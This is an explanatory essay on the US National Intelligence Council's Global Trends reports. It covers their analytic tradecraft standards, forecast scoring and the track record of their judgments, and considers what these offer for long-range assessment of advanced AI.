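# Using intelligence tradecraft for long-range assessments of advanced AI

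## What are the Global Trends reports, and what is analytic tradecraft?

Global Trends was a series of seven public reports on the long-term future of world affairs, which the US National Intelligence Council (NIC) published between 1997 and 2021. The NIC coordinates estimates across the American intelligence agencies. Each report had a horizon of thirteen to nineteen years, and most came out within a few months of a presidential inauguration, when a new or re-elected administration was working out its national security strategy.

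Analytic tradecraft is the set of rules and methods intelligence analysts use to reach, test and word their judgments. The rules cover everything from whether "likely" and "probable" may appear in the same report to what to do when an agency disagrees. Governments and AI companies now face a similar job with advanced AI. They have to judge what future systems will be able to do and how much harm could follow, on thin evidence, for readers who must act before the answer is known. The question is which of the intelligence agencies' practices suit that job.

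### The Council and its seven editions

The National Intelligence Council dates from 1979. Since 2005 it has been part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the eighteen U.S. intelligence agencies. The Council's senior members, the National Intelligence Officers, are each responsible for a region or a subject such as technology. According to ODNI's *Who We Are*, they coordinate the agencies' assessments, represent the agencies at White House policy meetings and consult outside experts. Under *50 USC 4033b*, the Director appoints the Council's members, who may come from outside government and serve at the Director's pleasure. *Seeking for Strategy* (2018), a short history by former Council chair Gregory Treverton, reports that the Council had 17 National Intelligence Officers and about 150 staff in all in 2017.

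| Edition | Published | Target year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trends 2010 | November 1997 | 2010 | 13 |
| Global Trends 2015 | December 2000 | 2015 | 15 |
| Mapping the Global Future | December 2004 | 2020 | 16 |
| Global Trends 2025: A Transformed World | November 2008 | 2025 | 17 |
| Global Trends 2030: Alternative Worlds | December 2012 | 2030 | 18 |
| Global Trends: Paradox of Progress | January 2017 | 2035 | 18 |
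| Global Trends 2040: A More Contested World | March 2021 | 2040 | 19 |

Four of the seven target years have now passed. Treverton remembers the 1997 edition as a classified experiment, but the National Intelligence Council's page for *Global Trends 2025* lists that 2008 edition as the Council's fourth unclassified report, so the first three were public too.

In 2025 the Director closed the unit that wrote the reports, so there will be no eighth edition for now. The Council still exists but is smaller. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) reported that it had lost about 20 people, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Jay Clayton, who became Director in August 2026, wants to return ODNI to its "traditional"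 work of coordination.

### Threat assessments, Estimates and Global Trends

American intelligence produces several kinds of forward-looking document, and they differ in who stands behind them as much as in how far they look.

The Annual Threat Assessment has the shortest range. The U.S. Code requires the Director, in coordination with the heads of the agencies, to send Congress an assessment of worldwide threats early each year. *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) describes the assessment released on 18 March 2026 as covering the most critical threats of the coming year. ODNI presented it as the work of the whole intelligence community.

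A National Intelligence Estimate is a formal judgment on one issue. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, written for members of Congress in 2011, describes how one is produced. Terms of reference first set the main questions and divide up the drafting. One or more analysts write a draft, and senior officials from all the agencies review it together, which can take a long time. The agency heads and the Director then consider the result. An agency that still disagrees can have its view included in the text or in a footnote. The conclusions are the Director's official position, and the Estimate goes to the President, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees. Most Estimates stay secret, though ODNI sometimes publishes the key judgments, as it did for one on "gray zone" conflict through 2030.

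Opinions differ on the value of this coordination. John McLaughlin, who ran the estimate process as deputy head of the CIA, told the staff of the 9/11 Commission that negotiation waters down the judgments. A 2004 review by senior intelligence officials found that Estimates rarely contained new analysis, because the drafters were usually compiling their own earlier papers. The Congressional Research Service saw at least one solid benefit, which is that the process forces analysts to confront and describe their differences. That benefit is compatible with McLaughlin's complaint, since a recorded dissent is valuable largely because negotiation has watered down the agreed text.

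The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* reports are published without interagency coordination or dissents. According to its foreword, the 2021 edition gives the Council's own perspective, not "the official, coordinated view of the US Intelligence Community", and is "necessarily more speculative than most intelligence assessments". It presents five scenarios for 2040 to widen readers' thinking, not as predictions. It still claims to follow the fundamentals of tradecraft by grounding its arguments in data, acknowledging what is not known, considering other explanations and avoiding policy advice.

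Estimates and Global Trends reports differ in the kinds of questions they address, as well as in how far ahead they look. Treverton describes much of the Council's Cold War work as solving puzzles, meaning questions that had an answer the Soviet Union was hiding, such as the accuracy of a missile. Secret sources help with puzzles, but they help much less with the state of the world in 2040, which does not exist yet. The Congressional Research Service drew a similar distinction among the Estimates, saying that they are most valuable where they rest on sensitive collection and may be no better than the work of leading academics on a topic as broad as China's next twenty years. AI raises both kinds of questions. What an unreleased model can do today is a puzzle, and its developer holds most of the evidence, while AI's effect on the economy or the balance of power by 2040 is the kind of question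 that Global Trends addresses.

Intelligence Estimates deal with foreign developments and do not compare American capabilities and plans with those of other countries, a convention that transfers badly to assessments of AI. In late 1990, intelligence assessments (not a formal Estimate) put the length of a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait at six months or more, with many casualties. Several senators relied on them and voted against the war, and the ground fighting ended within days. A former Senate staffer said the analysis fell short because nobody had given the committee an assessment of American forces against Iraqi ones, or told it that stealth aircraft would take part. An AI lab assessing the danger of its own model cannot leave itself out in this way, because much of what it has to forecast is its own conduct, including how well it will guard the model and whether it will hold back a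 release.

### Where modern tradecraft came from

Accounts of analytic tradecraft usually start with Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who led the Office of National Estimates, the Council's predecessor, from 1952 to 1967. Harry Truman's administration had created the office in 1950, after a run of surprises that included the first Soviet atomic bomb and the Korean War. Kent brought the habits of social science to the CIA. He thought analysts should stand behind the people who act, "with the book opened at the right page", pointing out facts they might be neglecting and analysing their options without choosing among them. *Estimating the estimators*, Griffin's 2026 essay on the Council's uncertain future, quotes the passage. The 2021 Global Trends report also takes its epigraph from Kent, a sentence disclaiming infallibility.

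Kent's successors found that analysts who keep their distance from policy, as he wanted, can lose touch with what policymakers need. William Colby, as head of the CIA, abolished the Office of National Estimates in 1973 and later complained of its "ivory-tower mentality". He replaced it with individual officers, who became the Council in 1979.

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, worked on a different problem, the biases in analysts' own thinking. His *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which the agency published in 1999, draws on experiments to argue that people tend to notice evidence for the explanation they already favour, and that knowing about this bias does little to remove it. Heuer therefore recommended that analysts write down their reasoning in steps, so that other people can challenge it. Structured analytic techniques grew from that idea. In one of them, the key assumptions check,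 analysts list the premises a judgment depends on and test each one.

Much of this was custom until the 2000s, when two failures led to formal rules. These were the September 11 attacks and the mistaken judgment, in the Estimate of October 2002, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. In 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created the post of Director of National Intelligence. McMahon (2024), writing for Harvard's Belfer Center, traces today's standards to a clause in that Act requiring the Director to make a person or office responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, independent of politics, based on all available sources and consistent with proper tradecraft. The result was Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which the Director first issued in June 2007 and replaced in January 2015.

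### The nine standards of ICD 203

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive's formal title, applies to every analytic product of the intelligence agencies. Four of its five general standards repeat the Act: be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, and informed by all available sources. The fifth is to follow nine tradecraft standards. In plain words, they tell analysts to:

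1. Say how good the sources, data and methods are, including their age, their gaps and any reason to suspect deception.
2. State how likely an event is and how well founded the judgment is, and explain where the uncertainty comes from.
3. Keep information apart from assumptions and from the analyst's own judgments, and say what happens to the judgment if an assumption proves wrong.
4. Examine plausible alternatives, above all when the subject is complex or when an improbable event would have large effects.
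5. Address what matters to the reader, including what the findings imply.
6. Put the main message first and argue for it clearly, with the contrary evidence in view.
7. Say whether the judgment has changed since earlier work on the subject, and why.
8. Make the most accurate judgment the information allows, and do not avoid a hard one for fear of being wrong.
9. Use charts, maps and other visuals where they make the point better than text.

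Analysts should also name indicators where they can. An indicator is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that one future is becoming more likely than another or that a judgment needs to change.

Each agency reviews its own products against the directive's standards, ODNI runs a review across all the agencies, and an ombuds hears complaints about bias or political pressure. The reviewers mostly grade method. Standard eight requires analysts to write clearly enough for someone to check their accuracy later, but the directive does not require agencies to record their probabilities and compare them with events.

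Insiders have doubts about the standards' effect. Treverton worried that they had made Estimates more cumbersome and analysts more averse to risk. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, warned that tradecraft can become something analysts perform to satisfy the bureaucracy, and pointed out that relevance to the decision-maker comes fifth on the list, on page six of an eight-page document. These are experienced people's opinions rather than measurements, but an AI lab that adopted the nine standards as a checklist would run the same risk.

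The January 2015 text of ICD 203 still appears to be in force. Technical amendments since then have made the ombuds more independent and required annual training in the standards. The Director reapproved the standards in June 2023, and the training rule probably dates from then. When ODNI announced its cuts in 2025, then-Director Tulsi Gabbard called updating tradecraft for the use of AI a priority, according to 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*. No new version of ICD 203 seems to have followed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* still gave the 2015 date in July 2026, and it does record amendments to other directives from February and March 2025. But it omits the earlier technical amendments to ICD 203, so there may have been a small change since 2025.

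### Probability, confidence and the scoring of forecasts

Standard two depends on the distinction between probability, which is how likely an event is, and analytic confidence, which is how well the sources and reasoning support a judgment. ICD 203 ties seven sets of words to ranges of probability, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. An analyst might give a 50 percent chance to a coin landing heads and, based on one old report, the same chance to a secretive government testing a missile next year. The analyst would have high confidence in the first forecast and low confidence in the second, because a single new report could move the missile forecast to 90 percent, while hardly anything would change the coin forecast. Because readers easily confuse probability with confidence, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

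Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives many events a 70 percent chance and about seven in ten of them happen, those forecasts are well calibrated. If only five in ten happen, the forecaster was overconfident. Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts, because events with a 70 percent chance still fail to happen about three times in ten.

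The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950, puts a number on each forecast. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, subtract it from the stated probability and square the difference. A 70 percent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. The forecaster's overall score is the average, and lower is better: 0 is perfect, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. (Brier's original formula adds up the gaps for both outcomes, which doubles every figure, so published scores sometimes run from 0 to 2.)

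Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*, so overstating or understating the probability worsens the expected score. If seven of ten events happen, a forecaster who said 70 percent each time averages 0.21, while one who was certain each event would happen averages 0.30.

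The second term matters because calibration alone is not enough. Imagine a hundred events, half of which happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 50 percent chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, but the forecasts don't show which events are more likely than others. Another forecaster gives fifty events a 90 percent chance and the other fifty a 10 percent chance, and the events happen at those rates. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but scores better, at 0.09, because the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.

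To calculate any of this, a scorer needs a stated probability, a date, and an event that someone can later check. A judgment that an attack is "likely" this year can be scored within twelve months, but a dated claim about 2040 can't be scored until 2040. A scenario without a probability can't be given a Brier score.

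## How were the Global Trends reports built?

The National Intelligence Council's first Global Trends report, *Global Trends 2010* (1997), had no scenarios. It gave a single forecast of the most likely developments in the main countries and regions by 2010. Participants had discussed alternative scenarios at the conferences behind the report, but the Council chose not to print a long list of them and did not try to forecast surprises. The Council explained in the scope note that "genuine discontinuities", or sharp breaks with the past, are rare. It later abandoned nearly all of this approach.

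In autumn 1996, the Council and the National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies held the conferences at the university in Washington. Officials, academics, journalists and business people attended, and their comments were not attributed by name. Richard Cooper, then the Council's chairman, led further discussions, and Barry Lowenkron, who ran its analytic group, drafted most of the text. It covers six global trends, from population to military technology, and then each region. The Council gave the report a limited release in February 1997 and, because interest continued, reissued it for the public in November.

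Thomas Fingar, who chaired the Council a decade later, had a lower opinion of this first attempt. At the National Intelligence Council's *Press Briefing* (2008) for the fourth edition, he described it as intelligence analysts talking among themselves and making their best guess at the future. That is a little unfair to the conferences, though the outsiders mainly supplied ideas and a small group of insiders decided what was likely.

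### Drivers and outside experts

For the second edition, *Global Trends 2015* (2000), the National Intelligence Council began with drivers, which are broad forces, such as population growth, that push events in a particular direction. The report lists seven: demographics, natural resources and the environment, science and technology, the global economy, governance, future conflict, and the role of the United States. The role of the United States was a new driver in this edition.

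Several dozen specialists from inside and outside government met for two workshops in September and October 1999. They chose the main factors and trends at the first, and at the second they combined these in different ways to make four scenarios for the world up to 2015. An appendix has a grid describing how each factor behaves in each scenario. For example, the world gains a billion people in all four. In "Inclusive Globalization" strong economic growth relieves much of the resulting pressure, while in "Pernicious Globalization" stagnant economies don't have enough jobs for the added people, and migration sets poor countries against rich ones.

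A grid like this is useful because it makes the writers decide what happens to food and water even in a story about great-power rivalry. They can also look for results that all four stories share, such as the decline in American global influence here.

The Council left that finding in the appendix. Tom Engelhardt, a critic of American foreign policy, contrasted it with the confident passages on American dominance in the main text. He argued in Common Dreams (2008) that when committees negotiate a picture of the future, officials end up reading what they already believe. Much of the essay is mockery made with hindsight, but this criticism has some merit, because the workshops had produced the less comfortable answer more than a year before publication.

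The Council had consulted widely. It lists thirteen conferences held in support of the edition, on subjects from migration to the arms industry, with partners that included the RAND Corporation and the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. In October 2000 it discussed the draft with outside experts such as the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye. The National Foreign Intelligence Board, made up of the heads of the agencies, approved the paper for publication, although the Council's chairman, John Gannon, wrote that the Council itself was responsible for the conclusions. Criticism continued after publication. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, gathered fourteen commentaries from scientists, officials, activists and defence analysts in *The U.S. National Intelligence Council's Global Trends 2015* (Carroll, Cincotta and colleagues), and the Council's acting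 chairman replied at length.

An intelligence body has a good reason to seek outside help with long-range assessments. Treverton, who chaired the Council during Barack Obama's second term, wrote in 2021 that hardly any of its secret information helps much in looking more than a year or so ahead. Even a government's secret plans change. There are exceptions, such as a secret weapons programme with a ten-year schedule. But most of the information that helps over fifteen years, such as birth rates, is public, and most of the people who study it work at universities and companies.

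Treverton also had a practical reason for wanting the reports unclassified. Officials given a long secret document about the distant future would thank the Council and never open it. If they read about an unclassified report in the press, they would ask their assistants what the Council was doing.

### Certainties, uncertainties and letters from the future

For the third edition, *Mapping the Global Future*, the Council held six seminars on five continents, and several hundred foreigners took part. The edition opens with a table that pairs "relative certainties" with "key uncertainties" about the same subject. In one row, the certainty is that globalization is largely irreversible, and the uncertainty is whether it will pull in lagging economies.

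The edition also turned its scenarios into fiction. "Davos World" is a letter from the head of the World Economic Forum, "Pax Americana" a diary entry by a UN secretary-general, "A New Caliphate" a letter from an imagined grandson of Osama bin Laden, and "Cycle of Fear" an exchange of messages between arms dealers. Fiction helps readers imagine how people would respond to a new situation. It can also mislead them, because added detail often makes a story feel more likely even though it makes the story less likely to come true exactly as told.

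In the fourth edition, published in November 2008, the National Intelligence Council split the table in two. The first part lists seven relative certainties, each with its likely impact. The second lists eight key uncertainties with their potential consequences, such as whether the world will move away from oil and gas by 2025 and what either outcome would mean for Russia and Iran. This is more useful to a policymaker than the earlier version because it shows what would follow from each judgment. But the Council attached no probabilities to its certainties, and some are hard to test. One is that terrorism is unlikely to disappear by 2025, but its appeal "could lessen" if the Middle East's economies grow and youth unemployment falls. It is hard to think of any outcome other than the end of terrorism that would prove this wrong.

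The Council began work on this edition in November 2007 and chose its drivers from scratch. Fingar said it had made no effort to re-examine the drivers of earlier editions, which were "no better or worse than other factors". Contractors organised much of the discussion. PFC Energy International arranged meetings in three regions to begin building the scenarios, and the Long Term Strategy Group's *2025 Security Environment* summarises three workshops on the future of war from spring 2008. The Council also commissioned a study of disruptive technologies. It then posted drafts online for many people to criticise, and took them to dozens of meetings in the United States and abroad.

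At the foreign meetings, the Council asked what people thought the United States would do. American intelligence agencies do not analyse their own country, and critics had complained that the previous edition ignored the United States, "the 500-pound gorilla". Asking foreigners was a way around the rule, but it produced little detail. Fingar recalled that the question surprised officials from other governments, who slept on it and came back the next day unsure whether they wanted to answer. The answers did suggest that people wanted American leadership with more consultation.

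The financial crisis arrived while the Council was finishing the text. The Council completed the last draft about ten days before sending it to the printer, toned down some of the language on growth and globalization, and kept to its publication date. When a reporter asked whether two more months would have changed the findings, Fingar said probably not. Mathew Burrows, who led the drafting, said the Council might later find it had been "a little timid" about how soon some of the changes would come.

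### Six criticisms and the 2030 edition

Burrows's worry about speed came up again in a review of the first four editions, which the Council commissioned from academics before it started on the fifth. The National Intelligence Council's *Track Record of Global Trends Works*, a post on the public blog it set up for the new edition, reports six criticisms:

1. **The United States.** Earlier editions took a central American role for granted. The reviewers wanted the Council to consider how other powers would respond if American power declined, or if the United States decisively reasserted it.
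2. **The main actors.** The Council had described the gradual rise of nonstate actors without making clear how they and states fit together.
3. **Speed.** It had the directions right, with China rising and Russia declining, but tended to underestimate how fast things would change.
4. **Crises.** A series about "trends" suggests continuity. The reviewers recommended working out how trends, crises and sudden breaks are related, and thought the fourth edition had come close to a new view of this.
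5. **Ideology.** The reviewers conceded that ideology is hard to define or measure, but they wanted more attention to smaller shifts in belief that change how people behave.
6. **Knock-on effects.** The Council should look further at second- and third-order consequences, perhaps with more war games and simulations.

The Council held a conference on how to fix these problems and used the results to design *Global Trends 2030*. The report separates four "megatrends", which should continue in any plausible future, from six "game-changers", which could lead to different futures. This distinction builds on the earlier tables of certainties and uncertainties. The megatrends are the empowerment of individuals, the spread of power among countries and networks, demographic change, and growing demand for food, water and energy.

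Several of the changes match the criticisms closely. The role of the United States became one of the game-changers, as did the gap between what governments can manage and what they need to manage. In one of the four scenarios, "Nonstate World", cities, companies and other groups take the lead on global problems. The report covers crises in a table of "black swans", unlikely events with very large effects, including a severe pandemic and a collapse of the European Union. It also has a short section on ideology.

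The criticism about speed is harder to answer with a new chapter or table. If analysts regularly underestimate how fast things will change, the remedy is to compare their projected rates with the actual ones, subject by subject, and correct the next set of projections. Adding a list of shocks does not correct this error, since a trend can move faster than forecast without any shock. The Council left readers to judge how well it had met the six challenges.

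### Several time horizons at once

For the 2017 edition, *Paradox of Progress*, Treverton's team at the National Intelligence Council reached more than two thousand people in over thirty countries, including students in Mexico City and entrepreneurs in Bangalore. The main change was that the report divided its analysis by time period. It starts with trends already under way, moves to a "near future" of rising tensions over about five years, and ends with three scenarios for the next twenty years. In "Islands", countries turn inward. In "Orbits", major powers compete for spheres of influence. In "Communities", local governments and private groups take over much of what national governments used to do.

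The shorter horizon gave officials material they could use within a single presidential term. The scenarios also have decision points, where a different choice could lead to a better or worse result. Imagined headlines throughout the text show what a sudden break might look like. In one, dated November 2018, a hacker alters online payment accounts just before the Christmas shopping season, and financial markets crash.

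This table sets out the main method of each edition, listed by its target year.

| Target year | How the Council organised the analysis | Futures described |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Six global trends, then regions | One most likely picture |
| 2015 | Seven drivers | Inclusive Globalization, Pernicious Globalization, Regional Competition, Post-Polar World |
| 2020 | Relative certainties beside key uncertainties | Davos World, Pax Americana, A New Caliphate, Cycle of Fear |
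| 2025 | Certainties with impacts, uncertainties with consequences | A World Without the West, October Surprise, BRICs' Bust-Up, Politics Is Not Always Local |
| 2030 | Four megatrends, six game-changers | Stalled Engines, Fusion, Gini-Out-of-the-Bottle, Nonstate World |
| 2035 | Current trends, near future, distant future | Islands, Orbits, Communities |
| 2040 | Structural forces, emerging dynamics | Renaissance of Democracies, A World Adrift, Competitive Coexistence, Separate Silos, Tragedy and Mobilization |

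The method changed every time, so each team could fix what it disliked about the last edition, but readers cannot follow the answers to a fixed set of questions from 1997 to 2021. The Council did sometimes compare one edition with its predecessor. In *Global Trends 2015*, for instance, it listed the judgments it had changed and acknowledged that the first edition had missed the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98.

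### The making of Global Trends 2040

According to the National Intelligence Council's *Foreword* to the last edition, the Strategic Futures Group, the unit responsible, first examined past editions for lessons. It then consulted widely, collected data and commissioned research. After that, it outlined and drafted the report and asked for criticism from inside and outside government.

The consultations included high school students in Washington, civil society organisations in Africa and environmental groups in South America. John Ikenberry, a Princeton scholar of international relations, helped lead workshops over three years of research. The National Intelligence Council's *GT2040 Acknowledgements* names fourteen organisations that carried out research or delivered commissioned assessments, including RAND, Oxford Economics and the Brookings Institution. Contractors ran simulations and scenario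 exercises on the main uncertainties, which the reviewers had asked for a decade earlier. A separate team of regional experts wrote five-year and twenty-year outlooks.

The Council also names 26 people who commented on early drafts and outlines. Five of them, including Ikenberry, had taken part in the workshops, and at least two others are listed among those who wrote papers, organised workshops or gave presentations. These reviewers knew the project well, which helps, but someone who has spent three years helping to frame a project's questions is less likely than a newcomer to notice if they are the wrong ones.

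To build the scenarios in *Global Trends 2040*, the National Intelligence Council asked how severe the global challenges would be, how states and nonstate actors would engage with the world, and what states would prioritize. Even two possible answers to each question would give eight combinations, but the Council wrote up five scenarios. The report's overview describes one, "Competitive Coexistence," in which the United States and China trade heavily while competing for influence and technological leadership. In another, "Tragedy and Mobilization," a global food catastrophe leads the European Union and China to head a coalition on climate change and poverty.

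Treverton also thought that the edition looked only five to ten years ahead, despite its date, and that it needed some wild cards, such as the collapse of Russia or the use of a nuclear weapon. Earlier editions had included similar material: *Global Trends 2015* listed possible shocks, the 2030 edition had black swans, and Treverton's own edition had headlines.

### What the models contributed

The main quantitative tool behind the series was International Futures, a computer model that Barry Hughes developed at the University of Denver. It simulates most of the world's countries year by year. Its equations connect population, economic output, education, energy, farming and other systems, so a fall in the birth rate, for example, later reduces the number of workers and affects growth. According to the University of Denver's *U.S. National Intelligence Council’s quadrennial Global Trends reports*,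 staff at the university's Pardee Center, where the model is based, contributed forecasting expertise to four editions.

For the 2025 edition, Hughes helped with the scenarios and with plotting the possible paths of the major powers. The model gave each country a power score by weighting and combining its economic output, defence spending, population and technology. The choice of weights can change which country ranks higher. Suppose that country A has 20 percent of world output and 5 percent of world population, while country B has 15 percent of output and 18 percent of population. If output counts for four-fifths of the score and population for one-fifth, A leads by 17 to 15.6. If they count equally, B leads by 16.5 to 12.5. A forecast that one power will overtake another therefore depends partly on how power is defined.

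The Council also used simpler projections. For the 2017 edition, it calculated from United Nations figures that 850 million people would reach working age between 2015 and 2035, down from 1.2 billion in the previous twenty years. Demographers can make that kind of projection with some confidence because most of the people counted have already been born.

### Structural forces and human choices

The same reasoning explains the layout of *Global Trends 2040*. It begins with structural forces in demographics, the environment, economics and technology, where the Council thought it had enough data to make projections "with a reasonable degree of confidence". For example, everyone who will be 20 or older in 2040 was already alive when the report came out. The report then turns to emerging dynamics, meaning how societies, states and the international system might respond. The Council was less sure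 of these because they depend on choices people have yet to make. A new government, for instance, can reverse a country's foreign policy within weeks.

Fingar had made a similar argument in 2008, calling demography "as close to certainty as there is" in social science. Climate scientists had also told the Council that no action would alter the effects of climate change before 2030.

The argument works less well for the other two structural forces, economics and technology. In 2000 the Council said that it could be fairly confident about population and natural resources, but that its judgments on science, technology, growth, governance and conflict were more speculative, because they depended on what societies and governments would decide. By 2021 it had moved economics and technology into the more confident group.

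The earlier classification seems better, at least for technology. Everyone who will be thirty in 2040 was born before 2021, which puts a firm limit on their number. There is no comparable limit on what machines will be able to do by then, because that depends on research nobody has done yet, how much investors spend, and what governments allow. An assessment of AI that treats technical progress as a structural force, and only people's responses as uncertain, is likely to be too confident about technical progress.

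## Which Global Trends judgments held up, and which failed?

The National Intelligence Council did best with slow changes that had already begun. It correctly expected Asia to grow richer, rich countries to age and North Korea to build missiles that could reach the United States. It did badly with abrupt events, foreseeing neither the September 11 attacks nor the 2008 financial crisis, and it misjudged Russia more than once. Some of its other errors are harder to attribute to bad luck, because it mistook one year's conditions, such as a boom or a high oil price, for a lasting trend.

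Journalists have done much of the checking. Pavgi's *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015* checked the 2015 edition's judgments on conflict against events up to December 2014. In January 2020, Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* sorted the 2020 edition's judgments into right, partly right and wrong. The Washington Times (2012) collected failures from the first two editions. The sharpest critique was *Trending Upward* (2012), a Foreign Policy magazine article by Horowitz and Tetlock, two political scientists at the University of Pennsylvania.

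### Fifteen judgments

The table gives verdicts on fifteen judgments, most of which these critics singled out. "Direction" means which way a trend would go, "speed" means how far something would get by a date, and "break" means a sudden change. The verdicts account for events up to late 2026, so some differ from the journalists' own.

| Published | Judgment | Type | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
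| 1997 | Within 15 years North Korea will be transformed, with "elimination of military tensions on the peninsula" | Break | It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and is still hostile to the South | Miss |
| 1997 | The Russian central government's loss of authority "will not be easily reversed" | Direction | Vladimir Putin restored central control in the 2000s | Miss |
| 1997 | Internal problems will stop China from becoming the region's dominant military power by 2010 | Speed | The United States was still stronger there in 2010 | Narrow hit |
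| 2000 | Terrorists will keep attacking "U.S. military and diplomatic facilities abroad" | Break | They did, but in 2001 al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people inside the United States | Miss |
| 2000 | World growth will return to the high levels of the 1960s and early 1970s | Speed | Growth stayed lower, and the 2008 crisis caused a world recession | Miss |
| 2000 | Iraq "could also develop a nuclear weapon" by 2015 | Speed | Inspectors found no active programme after the 2003 invasion | Cannot be scored |
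| 2004 | The rise of China and India will "transform the geopolitical landscape" | Direction | China's rise did; India's has mattered less so far | Hit |
| 2004 | North Korea will have missiles that can reach the United States "well before 2020" | Speed | It tested missiles with that range in 2017 | Hit |
| 2004 | The United States will have "dramatically altered alliances" in Europe and Asia | Direction | It has quarrelled with allies over trade, defence spending and Greenland | Hit |
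| 2004 | Populists will become "a potent political and social force", mainly in Latin America and Asia | Direction | They also won power in the United States and parts of Europe | Partial |
| 2004 | A new caliphate attracts followers online | Scenario | The Islamic State declared one in 2014 | Partial |
| 2004 | Moscow regaining control over former Soviet states "seems improbable" | Break | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion of Ukraine in 2022 | Miss |
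| 2004 | Globalization is largely irreversible | Direction | Trade stayed high, but governments raised barriers, most sharply in 2025 | Mostly a miss |
| 2008 | "Energy scarcity" will be a driving factor in geopolitics | Direction | Fracking made the United States the world's largest oil producer | Mostly a miss |
| 2008 and 2017 | A pandemic could disrupt travel and strain relations between countries | Scenario | COVID-19 spread around the world in 2020 | Hit, as a warning |

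Of the fourteen judgments that can be scored, five are hits, two are partial hits and seven are misses. All three breaks are misses. The directions did worse than one might expect, with two hits and one partial hit out of six. The academic review of the first four editions had faulted the Council on speed, not direction. David Adesnik, a defence researcher writing in the Washington Examiner's *The World of 2030*, objected that some directions had also been wrong, citing Russia and North Korea. The table supports him, although critics tend to pick out striking failures.

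### Where the Council was right

The North Korean missile forecast is probably the best in the series. The Council made it two years before the country's first nuclear test. It gave a date, described a capability that outsiders could observe, and included some of the consequences. According to Defense One, the Council expected the missiles to deter an American attack and to make allies in the region consider nuclear weapons of their own. The forecast was helped by the fact that a missile programme takes many years and leaves physical evidence, such as engine tests.

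The Council's earlier judgments on weapons were less accurate, mostly because their dates were too early. In 2000 it wrote that North Korea could deploy several Taepo Dong-2 missiles by 2005 and that Iran could test an intercontinental missile as early as 2001. Pavgi found that North Korea had still not deployed the Taepo Dong-2 by late 2014, and that the International Institute for Strategic Studies had called an Iranian intercontinental missile a "distant prospect" the year before. Analysts warning of a weapon have a reason to give the earliest plausible date, because a late warning does more harm than an early one. The Council underestimated how fast China would rise but overestimated how fast its adversaries would develop missiles. An AI assessment could make both mistakes if one team projects economic effects and another gives the earliest date for a dangerous capability.

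Critics and contributors disagree about how much credit the Council deserves for its judgments on China. Horowitz and Tetlock accept that the 1997 judgment was technically correct but note that most of the passage was about China's internal problems at the time. In their view, the Council fully accepted China's rise only in 2004, when that was no longer a forecast. David Gordon, a main author of the 2000 edition, told Defense One that its main success was predicting how important China would become, which few people took for granted then. The edition's military forecasts support Gordon's view. The 2000 edition predicted that China would combine naval and air forces against Taiwan and rivals in the South China Sea, and would have "tens to several tens" of nuclear missiles aimed at the United States by 2015. The Pentagon counted 50 to 60 Chinese intercontinental missiles that year.

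The 2004 edition treated China and India as a pair of new powers. Both have grown a lot, but China's economy is now more than four times the size of India's, so a government that had planned for the two to be equally important would have divided its attention badly.

The forecast of changing alliances has mostly held up. The Council expected European allies to put the European Union ahead of NATO, and the United States to question the value of its alliances once the shared Soviet threat had gone. The first Trump administration did question it, and the second has gone further. But Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, because Russia had again become a common threat to Europe. The Council foresaw the strain on the alliance but missed the main force holding it together, because it had largely ruled out Russia as that kind of threat.

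The pandemic warnings held up well. The 2008 edition described a new, highly contagious respiratory illness that might start in China or Southeast Asia. In the 2017 edition's "Islands" scenario, a pandemic in 2023 sharply reduces travel and slows trade. The same edition warned that more travel and poor health services would make infectious diseases harder to manage. The National Intelligence Council conceded in 2021 that, despite these warnings, it had "lacked a full picture" of how disruptive a pandemic could be.

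Foreseeing some pandemic took little special insight. The world had four influenza pandemics between 1900 and 2009 (1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009), or about one every 27 years. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the seventeen years covered by the 2008 edition is 1 − e^(−17/27), or about 47 percent. Severe ones are rarer. If only the 1918 pandemic counts as severe in those 110 years, the same calculation gives about 14 percent. The Council could have published rough figures like these. Officials can dismiss a scenario that has no probability attached, but a 14 percent chance of a catastrophe is high enough to justify buying masks and planning for closed borders.

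### Where it was partly right

In 2004 the Council correctly expected populist leaders to exploit anger about inequality and the disruption that came with globalization. It looked for them in developing countries because the obvious examples at the time were there, such as Hugo Chávez in Venezuela. But the same conditions also existed in American and British towns that had lost factories.

The National Intelligence Council had corrected this by January 2017, when *Paradox of Progress* forecast more populism on the right and left and a "major backlash" against seventy years of freer trade. The forecast was accurate, but it came after Britain's vote to leave the European Union and Donald Trump's election, so it is better evidence that the Council could update its views than that it could predict such changes.

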